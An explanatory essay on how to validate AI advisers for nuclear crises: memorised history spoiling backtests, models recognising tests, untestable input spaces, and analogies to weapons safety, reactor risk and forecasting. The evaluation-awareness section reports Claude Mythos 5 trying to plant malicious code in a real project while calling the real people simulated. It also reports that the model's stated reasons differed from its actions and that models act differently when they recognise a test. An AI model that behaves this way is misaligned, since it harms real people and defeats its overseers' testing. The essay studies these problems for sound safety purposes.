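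Even a partial memory can spoil a test. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, study backtests, which ask a model to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. They assume that memory pulls a forecast towards the true outcome:

P = (1 − w) × H + w × Y

A model's memory of what happened can pull its forecast toward the outcome, which is scored as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model with no such memory would have put the chance of war in 1962 at 40%. Because there was no war, its squared error would be 0.4², or 0.16. If memory pulls the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 20%, the error falls to 0.04, which is three-quarters of the reduction that perfect memory would give. The reduction is largest when the outcome surprised people at the time and the training text covered it heavily, as with the Cuban missile crisis.

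Testers usually look for contamination, where a model has already seen the answers in training, by comparing its scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tried this on five leading models, using only questions whose answers became known after the cutoffs. Four of the five still looked contaminated, because models legitimately know more about the months just after their training ends than about later ones. Zhang and Stadie also prove that no number of backtest scores can separate memory from skill without outside information, such as the scores of a similar model that never saw the answers.

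Telling a model to ignore what happened after a cutoff date fails because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge is from after that date, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). The questions can also give away answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that testers choose questions about the past knowing what happened next. Nuclear crises are an extreme case, since a model could infer from being asked about a past crisis that the crisis didn't destroy civilisation.

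Older kinds of software can also benefit from hindsight. A classifier may do well on a false alarm that was in its training data, and a programmer who has read about the June 1980 false alarm can write a rule to catch stray 2s. But developers of older software know what went into the system and can keep some cases back for testing, while developers of a general language model would struggle to remove every account of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis from its training text.

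Testers can write new scenarios instead. For Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, experts took situations from the research literature and generalised them until they no longer described a particular historical case. They then published the scenarios and the models' answers so that others could check the work, but future models may train on them as a result.

### Models trained only on old text

Another way to avoid contamination is to train a model only on text from before the crisis. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it learns), trained on English text from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish models, lists a family of smaller models called Ranke-4B, with training cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. The 1946 version's training text could cover Hiroshima, but not the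 first Soviet nuclear test in 1949.

Models with cutoffs just before the Cuban missile crisis already exist. *StoriesLM v1 1946*, the information page for one model, describes a series trained on American newspapers, with a version for each year from 1900 to 1963. But these models only fill in missing words, as Sarkar (2024) shows in the instructions for a later version, so they can't write advice.

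Historical models are also weak. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) asked several of them about events from before their cutoffs. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of events, while Luo and colleagues' own model did so for at most 6.2%.

Facts from after a model's cutoff date also leak into its training data. Luo and colleagues found that their model had information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which they traced to a long-running publication that the library had catalogued under the year it began. Talkie's training also left it with some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Its developers used modern Claude models to train it to hold a conversation, which they accept inevitably influenced its behaviour.

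A capable model with a clean cutoff in early October 1962 would still be useful. Testers could give it the documents Kennedy had, ask whether Soviet ships would try to break through a blockade, and check its answer against what happened, knowing it had not simply remembered. The same model could attempt every later crisis, although by 1983 its knowledge would be 21 years out of date. Comparing its scores with a modern model's would also help show how much the modern model relied on memory. Zhang and Stadie warn, however, that a comparison model that is too weak makes the effect of memory look larger than it is.

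Such a model could not show what an air strike on Cuba would have led to, because that never happened. Its success also would not show that a modern adviser was safe, since the two would differ in size, training text and later training. Testers would have to choose, with hindsight, which declassified documents to give it. Levine and colleagues stopped their training text at 1930 because later American works are still under copyright, and a 1962 model would need three more decades of them.

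Testers can also use a crisis that began after a model's training ended. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, did this with the war between Iran and the United States and Israel that began in February 2026. They chose 11 moments in the first week or so, gave the models only news published up to each one, and asked 42 questions that could later be checked against events. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics involving many actors, which includes an adviser's hardest task, judging what a rival intends. Each crisis can be used this way only for a limited time, because newer models will have been trained on accounts of it.

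### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A simulation is weaker evidence if the model behaves differently because it recognises the simulation. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

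That result shows that models can recognise a test when asked. In system cards, the reports published with new models, developers also record how often models mention being tested without being asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites about 9% of transcripts in one test of Claude Opus 4.7. Models may recognise tests more often than that, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

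Evidence on whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal workings to suppress its awareness of being tested, which in some cases made it more likely to misbehave. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found little effect on several openly available models, and another in which awareness made a model refuse more requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that the size and direction of the effect vary between models.

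The effect could make a nuclear adviser look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Let a be the share of test runs that a model recognises as tests. The measured rate of strike recommendations is then

measured rate = a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a, the share of test runs that a model recognises as tests, is 80%. A model that behaves well when it knows it is being tested might recommend a strike in 2% of the runs it recognises and 20% of the others. Testers would measure a strike rate of 5.6%, but the rate in a crisis the model believed was real would be 20%. Another model might escalate freely in the runs it recognises because it assumes nobody can get hurt, recommending a strike in 20% of those runs and 2% of the others. Testers would then measure 16.4%, but the rate in a crisis it believed was real would be 2%.

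The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, encountered both problems in 2026. During a cybersecurity test in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and described the real people involved as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested, so the institute could not tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra's attacks are also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

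Nobody appears to have shown this effect in a nuclear scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence that their findings extend beyond cybersecurity, and evaluation awareness is not among the seven limitations that Jensen and colleagues list for their nuclear benchmark. Testers could start by giving a model the same crisis twice, labelled once as an exercise and once as live. Different advice would reveal a problem, but matching advice would not rule one out, because the model might have treated both versions as exercises.

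There is good reason to expect the problem in nuclear tests. Almost everything written about the hours after a nuclear strike comes from fiction, theory or exercises, so a real crisis might look to a model like another exercise. The July incident shows that a model can mistake real people for part of a test. Anthropic describes four other incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation, although a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. An adviser that mistook a real crisis for a test might recommend a strike it would otherwise have advised against.

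More realistic tests would help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports test scenarios that none of the models could reliably tell from real use. But UK AISI had records of real use to compare the scenarios with, and nobody has records of a language model advising leaders in a nuclear crisis.

Older software can also behave differently in tests. Volkswagen's engineers programmed its engine software to recognise emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A missile classifier might react to small flaws in artificial sensor data that are absent from real data. Neither system can work out from the wording of a briefing that the crisis is invented.

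### More cases than anyone can test

If a crisis scenario has 20 details and each can take five forms, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, versions. No test could cover them all. Large sets of rules and classifiers that read satellite images also have too many possible inputs to test every one. Language adds more variation because officials can describe the same facts in many ways. An adviser that passed every test in English might still give different advice in another language, as Touchent found with Japanese.

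Open-ended answers are a testing problem more specific to generative models. A classifier's output is "missile" or "not missile", and a computer can count the errors. A generative model might propose a private message to the adversary, a partial alert or something no tester has thought of. Jensen and colleagues could score about 380,000 answers automatically because they had the models choose from a list of options. Reading that many free-form recommendations, at one minute each, would have taken one person about three years of full-time work. Another AI could do the marking, but someone would then have to validate that AI.

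Having models choose from a fixed list of answers makes scoring practical but excludes some advice they would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions, while the original list had offered only cooperation or refusal.

Test results also go out of date. Jensen and colleagues published their results for GPT-5.2 in August 2026, and by November the UK institute was reporting on GPT-6 Astra. The fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 shows how much can change between neighbouring versions. A government could keep using the version it tested, ideally on its own computers. League and Dawson recommend this for research, but point out that it means giving up the newest models, which may be the ones decision-makers use. Even if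 the version stays fixed, its advice can change with new instructions, documents or tools.

Retraining a classifier can also change its behaviour in unexpected cases. With a rule-based system, engineers can see which rules changed and decide which tests to repeat, although one new rule in a large system can interact with hundreds of others.

### What testers can learn more easily

Testers can run a generative model through a simulated crisis thousands of times. If the model never recommended a first strike in 3,000 runs, its true rate of doing so in that simulation would probably be below 0.1%. Human advisers can't be tested this many times, but older software can, and it usually runs faster and costs less.

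A generative model can also describe its reasoning in ordinary language. The models in Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the length of the recorded discussions among Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. These records can reveal a false assumption that a recommendation alone would not show, such as a belief that the adversary has no submarines.

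The stated reasons may not be the real ones, though. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the person it was about to attack was real and had nothing to do with the test. When they then asked it about the situation, about four additions were enough for it to usually answer that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When they instead let it carry on, it continued the attack in every run, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

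Asking a nuclear adviser whether a limited strike would be dangerous is therefore a poor substitute for seeing what it recommends. Testers can check its explanations by changing the evidence, as the institute did. If an adviser attributes its recommendation to a radar report, testers can delete the report and run the case again. If the advice stays the same, the report probably wasn't the reason for it. Testers can't do this with a human adviser, who would remember the first version.

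Unlike a missile classifier, a single generative model can attempt many related tasks, including some with known answers. Testers can ask it to work out how many missiles an air strike would miss, summarise contradictory reports or forecast the next week of a conventional war. Failing these tasks would be a good reason to reject an adviser, but passing them is weaker evidence of good judgement in a nuclear crisis. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, GLM and Gemini both refused arms-control cooperation about 70% of the time, but only GLM was among the most forceful models in a crisis. If behaviour can differ this much between two nuclear topics, good results on ordinary intelligence work may not carry over to advice about a nuclear strike.

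### Which differences belong to generative models

| Testing problem | Rule-based system | Classifier | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has already seen the historical case | Only through its programmers | Often, but developers can hold cases back | Almost always, for famous crises |
| It behaves differently in a test | Only if the rules or test data cause it | If artificial data differ from real data | Also if it infers from the wording that the crisis is invented |
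| Testers can't try every input | Yes, if it is large | Yes | Yes |
| Testers can't list every possible answer | Rarely | No | Yes, unless they impose a menu |
| An update makes old results unreliable | Yes, but engineers can read the change | Yes | Yes, and an outside vendor may control the timing |

Any complex software has too many possible inputs to test them all, and any machine learning system can change unpredictably when it is retrained. Other problems mostly affect generative models, which can remember famous crises, recognize invented ones and give open-ended answers. These problems make passing a replay or a simulation weaker evidence of how a model would perform in a real crisis.

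For example, suppose that 90% of good advisers and 45% of bad ones would pass a replay of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis if they had never read about it. A pass would then double the odds that an adviser is good. If reading about the crisis raises those pass rates to 95% and 85%, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. A failure would still be evidence that an adviser is bad, but weaker evidence than before, because a bad adviser would be three times as likely to fail as a good one, down from 5.5 times.

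## What other evidence could justify relying on an adviser

Evidence other than replays and simulations could also bear on whether to rely on an adviser. Engineers in other fields also have to judge systems whose worst failures they see too rarely to calculate a failure rate. Weapons designers need to know that a bomb won't detonate in a plane crash, and reactor operators need to know that a large release of radiation is very unlikely.

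### Weapons that must not explode by accident

The United States sets numerical limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident, such as a crash or fire. Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set essentially the same limits in 1968.

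Accident records could never show that a weapon meets these requirements. By the earlier formula for clean records, engineers would need about three million accidents without a detonation to show that the risk is below one in a million. They had a few dozen, some of them alarming. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes how a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, disabling or triggering three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its bombs and leaving a single low-voltage switch to prevent a detonation.

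In the late 1960s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories concluded that there had been too few nuclear weapons accidents for useful statistics, so they studied how components behaved in fires and crashes. They found that several basic assumptions were wrong. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and impacts could force switches closed.

The engineers then proposed designs whose safety depends on simple physical properties. A barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that cause detonation. A switch called a stronglink lets power through only after it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses. If the pattern had 24 pulses, a random signal would have a 1 in 2^24 chance of matching it, or about 1 in 17 million. Another part, the weaklink, has to work for the weapon to detonate, but it fails at a much lower temperature than the stronglink. If the weaklink fails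 at 300°C and the stronglink at 600°C, any fire that destroys the stronglink will already have disabled the weapon, however the fire started.

Engineers know that a weaklink will fail before a stronglink in fires they have never seen, because properties of the materials, such as melting point, are the same in every fire. Nobody knows of a similar property of an adviser, whether a language model or a set of rules, that guarantees good judgement in crises unlike those in its tests.

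A weapon in a burning aircraft also has an obvious safe state, which is never to detonate. An adviser that goes silent when unsure would be safe during a false alarm but could be disastrous during a real attack. Lightning could match the stronglink's pattern only by accident, but an adversary might deliberately feed an adviser misleading signals.

Weaver suggests that command and control could adopt more fail-safe features. For instance, engineers could keep an adviser physically disconnected from the equipment that sends launch orders. That would stop the software from launching anything itself, but a leader who believed its bad advice would still send a genuine order.

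### Weapons that nobody explodes any more

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992 but still has to judge whether its weapons would work. It does this partly by simulation. This is a limited precedent for testing an adviser in simulated crises, because the weapons simulations draw on many real test results. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) gives the official count as 1,054 explosive tests between 1945 and 1992. The NNSA (2022), the agency that maintains the warheads, states that its simulations rely on data from past underground tests.

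George Miller, a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) how physicists simulate a device that the United States once exploded and compare the result with measurements from the real test. In the testing era, they often had to adjust the simulation separately for each test, even within one family of designs. Today a single simulation can match all the tests of a broad category of warhead, often with little adjustment.

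A simulation that needs adjusting for every case may capture very little of how crises work, because anyone can match 20 past crises with 20 adjustable numbers. Testing it properly means running it with the same settings on cases that weren't used to choose them. Weapons physicists have hundreds of detonations to use for this, but no such cases exist for a crisis simulation that covers the days after a nuclear strike.

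Real tests could also show designers that they were wrong. In 1974 Miller joined a team working on a bomb called the B77, whose design used new concepts that the available software couldn't model. The design did not perform as expected. The team designed, built and tested a replacement in about four months, and it worked. Developers of a crisis simulation have no real crises to test it on, so they may never find out if it wrongly predicts that a limited strike will end a war.

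Physical laws can also expose mistakes. From the 1960s, simulations of past nuclear tests seemed to show energy disappearing, which would violate the conservation of energy. Physicists therefore knew that something in their understanding was wrong, although they took decades to find it. There is no equally firm law against which to check crisis simulations.

Miller's account also complicates this contrast. He writes that nobody has ever tested nuclear weapons in a statistically meaningful way, and that tests were often not the most important part of certifying them. Confidence came, and still comes, from expert judgement together with a wide margin between normal operation and failure. Rival teams do their own calculations and attack each other's conclusions, and the laboratory directors report to the president every year.

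Experts can vouch for a warhead on the basis of a few tests and a lot of judgement, but it is harder to do the same for an adviser because one detonation is a better guide to the next than one crisis is. Earlier tests don't change how plutonium behaves, whereas Pakistan's leaders came out of one standoff with India expecting different things from the next. Miller considers the method valid only for warhead designs close to those already tested, even with 1,054 tests to draw on, and he names overconfidence as the main risk for the laboratories.

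Governments could still copy the review process. Two teams could test an adviser separately, then try to overturn each other's findings before anyone approved the adviser. Such a review would catch careless work, but neither team would be likely to question a theory of escalation that both believed.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

Reactor engineers estimate the risk of accidents they have rarely or never seen by listing the failures that would have to happen in sequence, estimating a rate for each and multiplying. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used this approach to set a benchmark of less than a one-in-a-million chance of a large radioactive release per year of reactor operation.

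Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose setting a numerical safety limit for nuclear command and control systems that use AI. For example, states might agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million per year, whatever technology they use. In one sequence the article outlines, an AI system reports a threat that doesn't exist. Other systems may correct the error, or operators may catch it by checking the original data. If both fail, the false threat becomes the basis for a recommendation to strike.

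The table adds the leader's decision as a final step and gives each step an invented rate.

| Step | Invented rate | Whether testers could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser reports an attack that isn't happening | Once a year | In peacetime, from its output on real sensor data |
| An automatic cross-check misses the error | 1 in 1,000 | Mostly, by inserting false reports |
| Staff miss the error | 1 in 100 | Partly, in unannounced drills |
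| The leader orders a launch because of it | 1 in 100 | No |

If the failures are independent, the risk of an accidental launch is

1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million per year

which is exactly at the limit. Now suppose that one false report in 1,000 has a cause that defeats both the cross-check and the staff. The staff might, for instance, be checking the report against a summary that the same adviser wrote. That path alone contributes 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000 per year, which is 100 times the limit. Improving the cross-check or training the staff would barely reduce it, because neither works when the shared cause is present.

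Weapons designers face the same difficulty. Weaver notes that two safety subsystems that each fail once in 1,000 times will both fail only once in a million times if their failures are independent. To keep failures independent, designers can use two different stronglinks with different patterns and put barriers between parts. An adviser is harder to separate from the people who read its output. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that automation bias can weaken human oversight. If that happens, the staff's check fails in the same cases where the AI fails.

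Testers could measure some of the rates. If they inserted 3,000 false reports and the cross-check caught them all, they could conclude that it probably misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. If staff completed about 300 drills without a mistake, their error rate would probably be below 1 in 100, though people who suspect a drill may behave differently from people who think they are about to die. No test can measure the leader's rate. If it were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the total risk would be 10 times higher.

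The method also leaves out anything analysts didn't think to list. An analyst in 1959, for example, would probably not have included radar echoes from the moon. A more basic limitation is that the calculation covers only accidental launches. If an adviser working from accurate data recommends a blockade that leads to a deliberate nuclear war, the calculation does not count that war, because no component failed.

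Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify these risks confidently, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still be useful because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough. It would also reveal shared causes that engineers could remove, such as giving the staff a summary written by the adviser they are meant to check.

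### Forecasts as an indirect test

An adviser's judgement of other governments is one of the hardest parts to test, but some of it leads to predictions that can be checked. During a conventional war, testers could ask an adviser every morning whether a brigade will leave its barracks by Friday or a ceasefire will last the week. Because the events haven't happened yet, the adviser can't have memorised the answers. Forecasts are often graded by their Brier score, which is their average squared error, so lower scores are better. A single conflict could provide hundreds of questions, but many would depend on the same few decisions, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

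AI systems have become very good at this kind of forecasting. ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. But the institute last collected human forecasts in 2024, so it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts.

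Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the result in *Not So Fast*, objecting that those forecasters worked mostly alone, although teams do better, and that many of the questions were unlike the new geopolitical problems decision-makers face. It added that an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the betting-market prices the model was shown, so the model may have copied them. That would be a serious weakness in an adviser, because market prices would not reflect a government's secret intelligence.

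Good Judgment also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, writing that its professional forecasters had led AI in every contest "by a large margin". More recent contests don't support this. Metaculus compares a team of 10 professionals with a team of the best 10 AI forecasters, on a scale where zero means the teams did equally well. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 but only −1.25 in spring 2026, on 99 shared questions. In the summer it scored −0.26, a gap that chance could easily explain, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). This is better evidence of near-equality than ForecastBench because the human forecasts were fresh and hidden from the AI. Four of the 10 professionals still beat every individual AI forecaster.

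But the questions ranged from Tesla deliveries to geopolitics, and a good average can hide bad results on one subject. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested whether two older models, given no news, could predict if conflicts in various countries would escalate. Both predicted escalation in all 30 Myanmar cases, though it happened in only three, and both missed all six escalations in Colombia. Today's systems search the news and are much stronger, but testers should still score an adviser separately on the countries it would advise about.

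In April 2025, *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) found that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Most of the improvement at Metaculus came later, but the two main obstacles identified in the report remain. Such events are rare, and they often depend on the impulsive or secret decisions of individuals. Li and colleagues give some grounds for optimism about the second obstacle, since the models they tested on the 2026 war with Iran often based their analysis on each side's incentives and material limits rather than on political rhetoric.

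The rarity of nuclear use is harder to overcome. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of nuclear use this month at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and no nuclear weapon is used. Their Brier scores on that question are 0.0001 and 0.000001. That difference would be negligible in an average over hundreds of ordinary questions, where moving from 60% to 70% on an event that happens improves the score on that question by 0.07. Yet a leader might act very differently on a 1% risk than on a 0.1% risk.

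### From forecasts to recommendations

A recommendation requires a forecast for each option, but only the forecast for the option the leader chose can be checked against events. Suppose leaders raise the alert level in 50 standoffs and the rival pulls back in 40. An adviser that had put the chance at 80% each time would be perfectly calibrated. The same adviser might believe that the rival would have pulled back only 10% of the time without an alert, when the true figure was also 80%. It would keep recommending dangerous and pointless alerts without lowering its score.

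Good warnings can make an adviser's score worse. If an adviser puts the chance of an attack at 70%, and the leader sends reinforcements that deter it, the adviser gets a Brier score of 0.49, worse than the 0.25 it would have got for saying 50%. Testers can avoid this by asking for forecasts that assume the leader will respond in a particular way, but then they can score only the forecasts where the leader did respond that way.

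Governments could fill in a few of the missing outcomes by choosing at random between options when little is at stake, such as two dates for a routine patrol. That would test whether the adviser can tell how a rival's reaction depends on the government's actions, but only for minor decisions, because no government would choose at random between a blockade and an air strike.

Forecasting skill also doesn't settle how much risk of war a leader should accept to keep a commitment. A strong record of forecasting troop movements and ceasefires is therefore a good reason to use an adviser's forecasts of those events, but a much weaker reason to follow its advice on nuclear alerts.

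### Who has to prove what

How much of this evidence is enough depends on who carries the burden of proof. One possible rule would allow AI only on tasks where its answers can be checked against known correct ones. Another would allow any use in which AI beats the existing process on indirect tests. A third would ban all AI recommendations but allow other uses.

| Use | Only tasks with ground truth | Whatever beats the existing process | No machine recommendations |
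|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a launch | Allowed | Allowed if it does better | Allowed |
| Forecast troop movements | Allowed | Allowed if it does better | Allowed |
| Judge whether an adversary intends to attack | Mostly excluded | Allowed if it does better | Allowed |
| Recommend whether to escalate | Excluded | Allowed if it does better | Excluded |

The best argument for allowing only tasks with ground truth is that people can find out when the software is wrong and then fix it or stop using it. Lin's criterion implies that these tasks include much of the useful work, such as the faster missile tracking that Mineiro wanted. A government can also adopt the rule on its own, without an international agreement. Lin (2025) recommends self-imposed limits and notes that international agreements restricting AI would be hard to verify. The rule's weakness is that leaders still need someone to judge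 the adversary's intentions, and it leaves that job to people, who have not been validated either.

The argument for comparing AI with the existing process is strongest here. If software would give better advice than the current staff, keeping it out makes war more likely. Saltini and Pan similarly argue that the safety outcome is what matters, and that neither keeping a human in the loop nor banning certain kinds of AI guarantees a low risk.

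But this argument requires confidence that results on indirect tests carry over to a real crisis. Suppose the existing process carries a 2% risk of nuclear war per crisis. An adviser that has done better on every indirect test would lower this to 1% if those results carry over, and raise it to 5% if they don't. If q is the chance that they carry over, using the adviser reduces the risk only when

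q × 1% + (1 − q) × 5% < 2%

which means that q has to be above 75%. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about current models. GPT-5.2's behaviour did not carry over even from one set of simulated crises to another. The required confidence would fall if the possible harm were smaller, for example if staff used the adviser only to look for options they had missed.

Excluding all machine recommendations would avoid the need to estimate q. The leader would still get the tracking data, summaries and forecasts, and would lose only the output that is hardest to check in the few minutes available. Shanahan warns that using AI throughout the nuclear command system could give leaders false confidence in the information they act on. A recommendation is more likely to create that confidence than a list of facts, because a leader can follow it without thinking through the alternatives.

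But a ban on recommendations would be easy to evade. A system that reports a 90% chance of attack if the leader waits, and a 10% chance if the leader raises the alert level, has effectively recommended raising it. An effective ban would also have to cover forecasts that compare the leader's options, and those forecasts can't be fully scored against real events.
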